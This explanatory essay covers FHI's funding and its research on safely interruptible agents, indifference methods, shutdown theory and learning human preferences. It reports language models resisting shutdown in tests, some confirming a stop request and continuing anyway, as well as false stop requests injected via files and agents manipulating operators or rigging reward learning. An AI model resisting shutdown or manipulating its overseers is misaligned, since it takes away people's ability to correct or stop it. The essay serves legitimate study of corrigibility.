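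The donor and Open Philanthropy disagreed about how much FHI depended on Bostrom. The donor thought that other people had done FHI's best work of 2016, which suggested that FHI could grow without depending on its founder. Both views can be correct, because a single year's papers may owe little to Bostrom even if his book accounts for most of FHI's influence over a decade. For a funder deciding whether to pay for more junior researchers, the recent papers are probably the better guide, though one year is a short record.

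FHI asked the donor to leave it out of the next comparison, at the end of 2017. The donor agreed with regret, noting FHI's impressive list of publications and saying it would have been a strong candidate for donations. The donor did not report FHI's reason. Because FHI was left out, the 2017 comparison has no FHI spending figure to check against the £1.3m it had forecast.

### The 2018 award

Despite its doubts, Open Philanthropy made a far larger award of up to £13.3m, which the Future of Humanity Institute announced in October 2018. It was the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Only £6m was a firm commitment at the time, and the rest depended on hiring. Spread over the award's three years, the full amount would have come to more than three times FHI's 2017 spending each year.

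The largest parts of the funding were for Owen Cotton-Barratt's training programme for researchers, biosecurity and the Governance of AI Program. FHI's announcement also mentioned technical AI safety, but neither FHI nor Open Philanthropy published a sum for it.

Later records give different totals, partly because they mix currencies and distinguish the maximum from the money committed. Good Ventures' record, updated to September 2019, lists a maximum of £13,328,434, which matches the announcement, and a commitment of $12,066,809.93. By January 2021 Open Philanthropy had raised the maximum by £100,000 to £13,428,434 and the commitment to $12,250,810. At about $1.30 to the pound, a typical rate for those years, that commitment was worth about £9.4m, or 70 per cent of the maximum, and the remaining £4m or so still depended on hiring.

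## How can a learning agent be stopped without learning to avoid being stopped?

A reinforcement learning agent learns from everything that affects its reward, including being stopped by a person. If being stopped reduces its reward, the agent may learn to avoid the places where people stop it, or to disable the off button. In 2016 Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, showed that one common learning method avoids this flaw and how to fix another that has it. The paper came out of FHI's partnership with DeepMind, where Orseau worked.

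The Future of Humanity Institute counted over a hundred media articles that mentioned the paper. Newspapers wrote about a "big red button" for dangerous AI but missed that installing a button is easier than training an agent that does not learn to work around it.

### The robot in the rain

The paper's example is a warehouse robot that can either sort boxes indoors, for a reward of 0.6, or carry boxes in from outside, for a reward of 1. The designers set these rewards correctly, because they care more about the boxes outside. But it rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, and the robot gets no reward. Going outside therefore earns an average reward of 0.5, less than sorting boxes, so the robot learns to stay in.

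If the robot found a way to jam its shutdown button, the learning process would favour jamming it, because that would raise the average value of a trip from 0.5 to 1. Orseau and Armstrong warn that trying to fix this by deleting the interrupted trips from the robot's training data is also likely to bias what it learns.

Their solution first changes how the robot is interrupted. A mechanism built into the robot temporarily overrides its choice of action and makes it drive itself indoors, so nobody carries it. The learning program then treats the interruption as something the robot did rather than as a fact about the world around it.

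An interruption scheme of this kind has three parts. The initiation function, *I*, gives each situation a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly it calls for an interruption. It might be 1 when an operator has sent a signal or when a sensor detects the edge of a cliff. The interruption policy, π<sup>INT</sup>, fixes what the agent does during the interruption, such as stopping its motors. Finally, θ<sub>t</sub> (theta) limits the probability that a call for interruption takes effect at time step *t*. If π is the agent's ordinary policy, the agent takes action *a* with probability

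θ<sub>t</sub>*I* × π<sup>INT</sup>(*a*) + (1 − θ<sub>t</sub>*I*) × π(*a*)

When *I* is 1 and θ is 0.9, for example, the agent follows the interruption policy nine times in ten and otherwise carries on as usual. Both numbers describe what the agent does once somebody has pressed the button, not how often people press it. The designers also decide whose signal counts, perhaps by requiring a digitally signed message, so that a passer-by can't stop the robot.

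### What counts as safe

To test whether an agent is safely interruptible, imagine letting it run for a long time with interruptions and then ending them for good. From that moment, the best possible policy would earn some expected total reward, *V*\*, and the agent's own learned policy would earn *V*<sup>π</sup>. The agent passes if

*V*\* − *V*<sup>π</sup> → 0

as the time before that moment grows. This has to hold for every initiation function and every interruption policy, with some sequence of θ<sub>t</sub> that rises to 1. In a weaker version, only the average gap over all the steps so far has to shrink to zero. Either way, the agent must end up acting as though no interruption will ever come again.

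This is a strange requirement for a reward maximiser, because interruptions will happen and will reduce its reward. Orseau and Armstrong prove that an agent which takes interruptions into account can fail the test. In their proof, the agent starts in a place where it can earn 0.9 at every step by staying. It can also earn 1 by moving to a second place, where it can earn 1 again but where an interruption forces it to take an action worth 0. The discount factor γ is 0.5. Without interruptions, the best policy is to keep moving, for a total of 2, while staying put is worth 1.8. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75. The agent that collects the most reward under interruption therefore stays put for ever, so it is never interrupted and never does what the designers wanted.

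### Why the probability may rise only slowly

The limit θ exists because agents need to explore. If operators stopped the robot every time it reached the loading bay, it would never find out what it could usefully do there, and it could not learn the best policy. Some attempts to interrupt it must therefore fail, at least for a while. The same conflict arises when a human overseer blocks an agent's dangerous actions.

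One schedule in the paper depends on *n*, the number of times the agent has visited a situation. The agent tries a random action with probability *c*/√*n*, and θ is 1 − *c*′/√*n*, where *c* and *c*′ are constants between 0 and 1. If the agent has *m* possible actions, its chance of trying a particular one on a given visit is at least *cc*′/(*mn*). The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent tries every action infinitely often and its estimates become accurate. If 1 − θ fell as fast as 1/*n*, the chances would shrink like 1/*n*<sup>1.5</sup> and their sum would be finite, so the agent might stop trying an action while its estimate was still wrong.

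With *c*′ at 1, the button has a one in ten chance of failing on the hundredth visit and a one in a hundred chance on the ten-thousandth. A smaller *c*′ makes the button more reliable but slows the learning. The agent draws a new random number at each step, so an operator who keeps signalling will usually get through quickly, but even one step's delay may be too long if the agent is at the edge of a cliff. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether θ could rise faster without losing the guarantee.

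### Q-learning and Sarsa

Whether an agent can pass the test depends on how it updates its estimates. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the total reward that follows action *a* in state *s*, and the learning rate α sets how far it moves after each step. Q-learning uses the rule

*Q*(*s*<sub>t</sub>, *a*<sub>t</sub>) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*s*<sub>t</sub>, *a*<sub>t</sub>) + α [*r*<sub>t</sub> + γ max<sub>a′</sub> *Q*(*s*<sub>t+1</sub>, *a*′)]

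and Sarsa uses

*Q*(*s*<sub>t</sub>, *a*<sub>t</sub>) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*s*<sub>t</sub>, *a*<sub>t</sub>) + α [*r*<sub>t</sub> + γ *Q*(*s*<sub>t+1</sub>, *a*<sub>t+1</sub>)]

The update rules for Q-learning and Sarsa differ only in the last term. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in the next state, whether or not the agent takes it. Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, which during an interruption is the forced action.

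Suppose the warehouse robot has already learned that, once outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and the forced action is worth 0. It now has to learn the value of going out, which brings no reward in itself. Let its current estimate be 0.6 and the learning rate 0.1, and ignore discounting. If nobody interrupts, Q-learning and Sarsa both raise the estimate to 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64. If an interruption comes, Q-learning makes the same calculation, because carrying a box is still the best action available outside. Sarsa uses the forced action's value of 0 and lowers the estimate to 0.54.

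| Method | Estimate after an interrupted trip | Estimate after an uninterrupted trip | Estimate in the long run | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1 | Go out |
| Sarsa | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.5 | Stay in and sort boxes for 0.6 |

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning passes the stronger version of the test if the world has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the learning rates and exploration follow suitable schedules. The second condition rules out irreversible accidents, which are often the reason for having a stop button. Sarsa fails even the weaker version of the test, but it needs only a small repair. The modified algorithm, Safe-Sarsa, draws an action from the agent's ordinary policy and uses that action's value in its update instead of the forced action's.

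They also proved that a far more capable agent, which no computer could run, passes the weaker test after small changes to how it explores. This agent goes through a list of all computable worlds in which each action has one fixed outcome, and acts as if it were in the first one that fits its experience. They offered it as a counterexample to the worry of Bostrom and others that a superintelligent agent may resist shutdown.

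### Paying the agent for what it loses

Before this paper, Armstrong had proposed a different remedy, compensating the agent for an interruption. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) developed the idea into a family of techniques, called "indifference" methods because the agent neither gains nor loses by influencing some event. One technique fixes the reward at a constant whenever the event happens. The agent then behaves as though the event were impossible, since nothing it does could change its reward if the event happened.

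Their example is a robot that hands out "18 and over" wristbands at the door of a concert and later serves drinks at the bar. It earns a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. It loses a point if a random check by a human shows that it misjudged someone's age, and another if it asks a visitor for identification. Humans check only one visitor in a hundred. The robot gives everybody a wristband because it can then expect 0.99 points per visitor, compared with about 0.5 if it judges ages honestly.

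The remedy is a one-off corrective reward at the moment when the robot moves from the door to the bar:

*C* = *V*\*(*R*) − *V*(*R*′)

Here *V*\*(*R*) is the most reward the agent could expect if the old reward function, *R*, had stayed in force, and *V*(*R*′) is what it expects under the new one. The correction cancels the points that an extra wristband would earn at the bar, so the robot has no reason to hand one out. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that such an agent acts optimally for *R* until the change and for *R*′ afterwards. If the change is a shutdown, the agent receives what it would have received by carrying on, so it gains nothing by preventing the shutdown.

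The same formula explains the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa. The correction is zero for Q-learning, because its update never used the forced action. For Sarsa, it is α times γ times the difference in value between the action the agent would have taken and the forced one. In the warehouse example, the correction is 0.1 × (1 − 0) = 0.1, which raises Sarsa's 0.54 to Q-learning's 0.64.

Indifference methods don't require the designers to understand the reward function they are correcting, which would be useful if the agent had learned a complicated one. But the designers need a good model of the world to calculate what the agent would have earned. The correction is also fragile, because the agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting it, and so has no incentive to keep it. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a small change to the formula that should make the correction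 more stable.

Indifference also does not make an agent helpful, because an indifferent agent has no reason to repair its off button if it breaks, or to tell anyone that it is broken. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, treats the whole subject as part of corrigibility, the larger problem of how to build an advanced agent that lets its creators correct their mistakes. Armstrong and O'Rourke hoped that later research would produce agents that actively help people to correct them.

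### How much does the guarantee cover?

The donor who compared AI safety organisations at the end of 2016 wrote that Armstrong's papers on interruption that year seemed to deal only with training, and did not stop an AI from predicting an interruption or trying to prevent it. The donor thought the work might gain some time but did not think it would be enough in the long run.

The point about training is only partly fair. Orseau and Armstrong were mainly interested in agents that keep learning while they work, so their training never ends. They also point out that designers could train an agent without interruptions and add the interruption mechanism afterwards. That would be safe if the agent had learned the best policy for the task, but the theorem does not guarantee safety if it had learned something else.

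Whether an agent would try to prevent interruptions depends on the kind of agent. A Q-learning robot would only waste time by jamming its button, because it already values a trip outside as if nobody would ever interrupt it. But in the paper's proof, an agent that predicts its own interruptions and plans for the reward it will actually receive stays put for ever. The donor was right about agents like that, and a more capable system might well be one.

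The guarantee also depends on the interruption going through the built-in mechanism. If a person picks the robot up and carries it indoors, Q-learning records that an attempt to carry a box earned nothing. It then values the trip at 0.5, as Sarsa does. Cutting the power could have the same effect. An agent that acts as though no stop is coming also does not prepare for one, so it may be halfway across a road when the signal arrives. Orseau and Armstrong recognised that scheduled stops, such as an hour's maintenance every night, might need a completely different solution.

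They did not claim that every learning method could be made safe. They were unsure about policy search, in which the program adjusts its policy directly instead of calculating it from a table of values. This gap matters more now because developers commonly use such methods to train language models by reinforcement learning. When the Future of Humanity Institute announced the paper, it wrote about reinforcement learning agents in general, but its annual review more accurately limited the claim to "certain" agents. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly describes the guarantee as holding for particular algorithms in the limit, not for deployed agents in general.

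Other researchers soon extended the scheme. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) deals with several agents that learn side by side, each with its own interruption mechanism.

### Later theory

Much of the later work is on agents that do take shutdown into account, and on goals that would lead them to accept it. One proposal, the off-switch game, came from Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to a machine's owner, and only the owner knows which. On average, acting immediately is worth 0, while waiting for the owner, who will switch the machine off in the bad case, is worth 5. A machine trying to benefit its owner therefore does better by leaving the switch alone.

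This argument assumes that the machine is trying to benefit its owner, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls achieving this a difficult open problem. That paper proposes a way to alter any goal so that the agent accepts changes to it. The argument also assumes that the machine has no better way to find out what the owner knows. If it does, it may prefer to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself, as *The Veto Variable* notes. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a related result that even an agent sharing its owner's goals may resist shutdown if it has information the owner lacks.

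Designers could instead rank the agent's goals strictly, so that no amount of success at the task makes up for the loss of its off switch. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an agent with such a ranking preserves the switch and waits for the human, at least over a single step. It also proves that accepting correction and doing good are separate properties. An agent might obey every order to stop and still cause harm if nobody gives the order in time.

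The philosopher Elliott Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a shutdown button, neither prevents nor causes the pressing, and otherwise does its job well. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out Thornley's theorem, which rests on six assumptions about the agent's preferences and planning. Under these assumptions, the agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen when it keeps running, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen after shutdown. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has tampered with the button.

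Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences only between futures of the same length, so it never considers a longer run better or worse than a shorter one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for incomplete preferences. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents on Thornley's principle in small gridworlds where they collected coins and could press a button to prolong the game. The agents learned to choose short and long games almost equally often and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in each.

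Thorstad argues that such an agent gives up too much. In one of his examples, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button, and the agent can collect more coins in the longer game. An ordinary agent chooses the longer game, but Thornley's kind picks at random, however many coins the longer game offers. Thorstad also doubts that the theorem shows shutdown to be difficult in the cases that matter most, because it describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. An urgent request to stop is evidence that something is wrong, and should change what the agent expects. This argument works only if the agent cares about what people want or about the harm they are warning of, so it faces much the same difficulty as the off-switch game.

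### Tests on language models

Researchers can now run such tests on working systems. In an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad reviews, thirteen language models worked through mathematics problems until a message warned them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2 per cent or less for the two OpenAI models, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Even when the instruction took priority over everything else, Grok 4 resisted in 2 per cent of runs. Researchers at DeepMind later tested three leading models and found that the resistance disappeared when the instructions explained how to shut down. Much of the original behaviour may therefore have come from a conflict between instructions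 rather than a general tendency to stay switched on.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), a larger study that Thornley co-wrote, supports part of that explanation. It inserted requests to stop into recordings of software work and collected 63,000 responses from seven models, which could check a digital signature to confirm that a request was genuine. The models failed to comply in between 0.8 and 3.6 per cent of cases, depending on the set of tasks. The highest failure rate was 11.7 per cent, for the open model Qwen 3.8 27B on command-line tasks, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3 per cent throughout.

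Without the signature check, Qwen's rate on the command-line tasks rose to 47.5 per cent and Fable 5's rose from zero to 23 per cent. But a model that obeys any request to stop is also easy to sabotage. When the researchers hid false requests in files that the models had to read, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, while Fable 5 stopped once and Qwen never did. A reliable way of recognising the operator therefore matters a great deal, and Orseau and Armstrong had left this to the designers. It is not enough on its own, because some models confirmed that a request was genuine and carried on anyway, and their output often gave finishing the task as the reason.

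The warehouse robot's mechanism overrides its choice of action, but these language models read the request to stop as text and then choose how to respond. An operator can still end the program from outside, so the more serious danger is a model that acts beforehand to prevent this. Biyani and colleagues did not test for that, and they point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would get a perfect score.

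## Can a machine work out what people value from what they do?

A stop button only helps if somebody notices that the agent is pursuing the wrong goal. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) also studied how to give an agent a better goal in the first place. Evans (2017), in *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners*, listed writing the reward function by hand and learning it from human demonstrations as options. Learning from demonstrations is attractive because hand-written rewards easily go wrong, as with the vacuum cleaner that earns points by emptying its own bin.

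Inverse reinforcement learning starts with somebody's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy. A machine that has learned what a driver is trying to achieve might drive better than the driver, which a machine that only copies the driver can't do. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. According to *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, it was one of the techniques that people in the early to mid 2010s expected to use for AI alignment, meaning getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.

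Suppose a researcher has recorded the situations a person was in, *s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub> and so on, and the action the person took in each, *a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub> and so on. A common version of the method gives every candidate reward function *R* a starting probability, *P*(*R*), and then updates it:

*P*(*R* | actions) ∝ *P*(*R*) × π<sub>R</sub>(*a*<sub>1</sub> | *s*<sub>1</sub>) × π<sub>R</sub>(*a*<sub>2</sub> | *s*<sub>2</sub>) × …

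The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and π<sub>R</sub>(*a* | *s*) is the probability that a person who wanted *R* would take action *a* in situation *s*. The researcher can't calculate this probability without a theory of how people choose. The usual theory is that they choose nearly rationally, with some random error:

probability of *a* ∝ e<sup>α × value of *a*</sup>

This is the "softmax" or Boltzmann rule, and α (alpha) sets how reliably the person chooses the better option. If going to a café is worth one unit more than staying at home, a person with an α of 1 goes 73 per cent of the time, and a person with an α of 3 goes 95 per cent of the time. With an α of 0, the person is equally likely to go or stay. An α of 3 and a difference of one unit give the same probabilities as an α of 1 and a difference of three, so the data can't distinguish them, but this hardly matters because the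 person prefers the café either way.

### Temptation and false beliefs

People's mistakes are often systematic. Someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit makes the same mistake thousands of times, and a program that models all mistakes as random will infer that this person values smoking. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) includes two kinds of systematic mistake in its model of the person.

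One is false belief. The person in the model assigns a probability *p*(*s*) to each possible state of the world and revises it after an observation *o*:

*p*(*s* | *o*) ∝ *p*(*s*) × *p*(*o* | *s*)

The person then chooses what looks best according to these beliefs, and so may walk to a noodle shop that has closed.

The other mistake is time inconsistency, which Evans and colleagues modelled as hyperbolic discounting. An outcome *d* steps away counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value, where *k* measures impatience. With *k* at 1 and delays in days, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which counts as $55. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because the two count as $3.44 and $3.23. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the $100. The discount factor γ in ordinary reinforcement learning can't produce this reversal, because each extra day of waiting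 shrinks both sums by the same proportion.

The expected value of an action *a* in state *s*, seen from *d* steps away, is

EU<sub>s,d</sub>[*a*] = *U*(*s*, *a*)/(1 + *kd*) + E[EU<sub>s′,d+1</sub>[*a*′]]

*U*(*s*, *a*) is what the person enjoys at that step. The second term is the average value of what follows, where *s*′ is the next state and *a*′ is the next action. A "naive" person predicts *a*′ by assuming they will weigh things then as they do now. A "sophisticated" person sets the delay back to zero when predicting *a*′, and so foresees giving in to temptation.

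In the paper's example, Alice takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café but stops to eat at a donut shop on the way. Suppose, for illustration, that a donut is worth 10 to her, the café is worth 20, and *k* is 1. At the start, the café is six steps away and counts as 20/7, or about 2.9. The nearest donut shop, in another direction, is three steps away and counts as 10/4, or 2.5, so she sets off for the café. At the door of a second donut shop on her route, a donut counts as the full 10, while the café, two steps further on, counts as 20/3, or about 6.7, so she goes in. Beth, a sophisticated person with the same tastes, takes a longer route that avoids the second shop.

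A rational person with either taste would not have taken Alice's walk. A café lover would have kept walking, and a donut lover would have gone to the nearer shop. Evans and colleagues' program calculates how probable many combinations of beliefs, tastes, impatience, naivety and random error are, given the walk. According to its results, Alice is either extremely erratic or naive. If she is naive, she values the café more than the donuts, but not by enough to have resisted them.

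Because Alice is fictional and could not be asked what she wanted, Evans and colleagues asked people to interpret the same walks. They assumed that people are good at this in simple, familiar settings. In the first experiment, 120 people who had already seen two walks that suggested a taste for the café rated several explanations on a scale of 1 to 3. They gave the highest ratings to Alice yielding to temptation and Beth avoiding it. In the second experiment, 71 people without that background wrote their own explanations. The three most common kinds were also the three that the program scored highest. False beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation for both the people and the program.

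The third experiment tested preferences most directly. Fifty people saw someone choose donuts twice and the café once, and 54 per cent inferred that this person preferred the café. The program put the probability of that preference at 59 per cent, whereas a model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts. The human result is uncertain, because the reported margin of 7 percentage points includes an even split, but it suggests that people don't simply count choices. Agreement with human judges is also a limited test, since the judges and the program could make the same mistakes. Evans and colleagues named finding a better standard as a priority.

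### When the model of the person is wrong

Evans turned this approach into an online book, *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, with Stuhlmüller, John Salvatier and Daniel Filan. The Future of Humanity Institute described the book's aim as teaching readers to build richer models of human planning that include biases and limited reasoning. Readers can edit and run the programs in a web browser.

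In early 2017 Evans also wrote a post with Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, about what happens when such a model is wrong. In one case, a person walks to a café that has already closed. A program that assumes the person knew it was closed will infer that they like walking. In another, someone keeps forgetting their passwords, and the program infers that they enjoy resetting them.

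Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to write a paper. The work takes 1 unit of effort, and the reward for finishing falls very slightly each day. A rational person would write the paper on the first day or never, because waiting saves no effort and reduces the reward. Alice waits until the last day. After six days, the program that assumed rationality assigned a very high probability to the paper being worth less to her than the effort. A program that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned this a high probability.

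More data may not expose the error. If someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100, a model that assumes they enjoy boring tasks predicts their actions correctly 99 per cent of the time. A model that includes the goal but gets a few details wrong may predict less accurately. Steinhardt and Evans accepted that real behaviour contains more clues than this, since people study for an exam differently from how they read for fun. But they noted that simple models of word sequences had predicted text better than models based on grammar, so a more realistic model doesn't always make better predictions.

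### Opposite goals, same action

Evans and his co-authors hoped to improve the model of the person until the inferences came out right. Armstrong asked whether behaviour alone could ever show which model was right. He worked on this with Sören Mindermann, who did his part of the research at FHI, and they first posted their answer in December 2017. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into two parts: a reward function *R*, which is what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's rationality and bias. An observer sees only the policy that the two parts produce together:

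*p*(*R*) = π

In their example, another Alice is playing poker against Bob and can either call (match his bet) or fold. She holds a full house, and only one of Bob's 990 possible hands would beat it. Bob has been betting very confidently, but Alice calls.

She may want money. If she judges from the cards that she has, say, a 90 per cent chance of winning, with 100 at stake, calling is worth 90 − 10 = 80 to her and folding is worth nothing. Or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to charm him by letting him win. If she judges from his manner that she has a 10 per cent chance of winning, calling gives Bob an expected gain of 80, which is what she wants. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call.

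Stripped of the story, at least three combinations of planner and reward produce the same call:

| Planner | Reward for calling | Reward for folding | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the action with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Call |
| Picks the action with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Call |
| Calls whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Call |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. They call the proof trivial, since a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the same policy fits any reward function.

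Even if Alice played again with Bob's cards face up, an observer could not tell from her play alone whether she wants money. If she calls when she knows she will win, she may want money, or she may want to lose and always pick the worse action. The observer rules out the second explanation by assuming that people usually try to get what they want, but observation cannot establish that assumption. The ambiguity remains even when Armstrong and Mindermann give their imaginary observer perfect knowledge of what the person would do in every situation. They compare it to David Hume's point that facts about what is the case cannot by themselves show what ought to be.

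Because of this ambiguity, a machine acting on Alice's behalf could do as badly as possible by helping her win when she wanted to lose. If it tosses a coin to decide whether to help her win or lose, it loses half of what it could have achieved, whichever she wanted. A theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which Armstrong and Mindermann apply to this problem, shows that no strategy can guarantee a loss smaller than half of the worst possible one.

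### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this approach by measuring an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Any planner and reward that explain a person's behaviour also generate that behaviour, so a program describing them can't be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. The combinations in the table come close to this minimum because each needs only the behaviour and a few extra lines, such as "reward whatever the person does". A preference for simplicity therefore favours explanations in which the person is perfectly rational, perfectly perverse or completely indifferent.

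Choosing the simplest explanation also doesn't separate a reward function from its opposite, because (−*p*, −*R*) is only two minus signs longer than (*p*, *R*). The softmax rule has the same ambiguity, since reversing the signs of both α and the values leaves the choices unchanged. Evans and colleagues avoided this by requiring α to be zero or greater, which amounts to assuming that people aren't more likely to choose options they value less.

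The explanation that most people would accept as true is probably longer. It has to specify, for instance, how far an irrelevant number shifts what somebody will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine. It also has to specify what counts as a mistake, on which cultures, individuals and even the same person on different days disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this part of their case is a conjecture. Their proofs also assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent one in which the true explanation was the shortest. They found that counting a program's running time as well as its length did not remove the problem.

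Despite this result, machines may still be able to learn what people want. People work out each other's wishes all the time, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some beliefs, which they did not get from observation alone, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these beliefs normative assumptions, and a machine would need some of them too. They also suggest looking at how Alice reaches her decision. If her reasoning takes in the cards and calls when the chance of winning is above one half, she is after money. But someone would still have to identify which parts of her brain represent "cards" and "winning".

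### An agent that influences what it learns

A machine that acts while it is still learning what people value, rather than only watching them, may be able to influence what it concludes. An advertising system might manipulate people into buying a product and then treat the purchases as proof that they like it. Armstrong worked on this problem with Leike. *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016* (Krakovna, 2016) lists their workshop paper on agents that learn a reward function while also trying to maximise it. In mid-2017 the Future of Humanity Institute reported that the two were writing a paper on value learning.

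Armstrong, Leike and colleagues later gave the problem a full treatment in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020). In their example, a child decides on a career by asking a parent and adopting the answer. Being a banker earns a reward of 10 and being a doctor earns 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. The paper's term for such a learning process is "riggable". The child will ask the mother even if doing so loses a point under either goal, because 10 − 1 is still more than 1.

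A process is unriggable if nothing the agent does changes the reward function it ends up with on average, but the agent can still manipulate such a process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it may choose to swap the rewards, so that it earns the point if its own side loses. Each colour is equally likely to earn the point whether or not the agent swaps, so the process is unriggable. The agent swaps anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. A stronger condition is that the process be uninfluenceable, meaning that facts about the world determine the right reward function and the agent can only discover those facts.

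Armstrong and colleagues turned the career example into a gridworld of twelve squares, where each move reduced the agent's reward by 0.1. They treated the mother's answer as correct. The ordinary agent adopted the first answer it heard and, if it asked nobody, gave each career equal weight. The other agent pursued whichever career the mother would have named if asked.

| What the parents say | What the ordinary agent does | Its true reward | Reward of the other agent |
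|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, though it knows her answer, then takes the banker's money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the banker's money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

The case where both parents say "doctor" is the most worrying, because the agent avoids asking a question when it already knows the answer would lower its reward. It earns 4.9 by its own calculation.

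The remedy relies on a counterfactual, a question about what would have happened otherwise. An agent told to pursue whatever goal somebody writes in an envelope an hour from now can write the goal itself. It gains nothing by tampering with the envelope if it is told instead to pursue the goal that somebody would have written if nobody had switched it on. Armstrong and colleagues show that this turns any learning process into an uninfluenceable one, provided that somebody can define the counterfactual precisely. A serious drawback is that designers who want this protection must decide a great deal in advance and may be unable to correct their mistakes later, because a learning process that people can change while it runs is almost certainly riggable.

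### Adding assumptions, or asking

One response to the ambiguity is to accept that a machine needs assumptions and to choose them carefully. The models by Evans and colleagues do this by specifying which biases people might have. Another approach, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning from Russell's group, assumes that the person is trying to teach the machine, so a robot would interpret someone making coffee in front of it as a demonstration meant for it.

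Researchers can also ask people which of two outcomes they prefer. The machine shows a person two short recordings of its behaviour, *A* and *B*, and the person picks the better one. It then adjusts its reward function to fit many such answers, typically assuming that

probability of choosing *A* = e<sup>*R*(*A*)</sup> / (e<sup>*R*(*A*)</sup> + e<sup>*R*(*B*)</sup>)

In 2017 Leike helped develop this method of training agents by asking people for their judgments, and it later became important for language models. Asking people has practical advantages over observing them, though somebody has to pay for the answers. Smokers can say they would rather not smoke, and people can judge a backflip they could never perform.

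Armstrong and Mindermann's result also applies to comparisons, because an answer is an action. The formula is the softmax rule again, and with the signs reversed it would fit a person who always names the worse recording. The method works because it is reasonable to assume that people mostly say what they prefer when asked a simple question. This is far more plausible than assuming that everything they do is rational, but it has limits, since people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Armstrong and colleagues add that a person who gives feedback during training can correct a faulty reward, but that an agent rewarded for good feedback may learn to manipulate the person.

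### What later research has proved

Research on mistaken models has largely confirmed the concerns of Steinhardt and Evans. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) concludes that very mild errors in the model of the person can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reviews a related theorem that the softmax rule, given unlimited data, leads to the right policy only if the person takes the best action more often than any other. Someone who gives in to donuts two times out of three does not meet that condition.

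Schwarzer and colleagues accept the limit that Armstrong and Mindermann found and try to supply the missing information as data. They train a program on examples of behaviour paired with the reward function behind each, so it learns directly how behaviour indicates goals. They prove that with enough data the program does as well as anyone could from the same evidence. In robot-arm simulations, it inferred the goal from very poor demonstrations about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed. The guarantee holds only if people behave the same way when the program is used as they did in the training examples. The examples also need known goals, which are easy to get when a researcher tells someone which object to reach for, but which nobody has for what a person wants from life.

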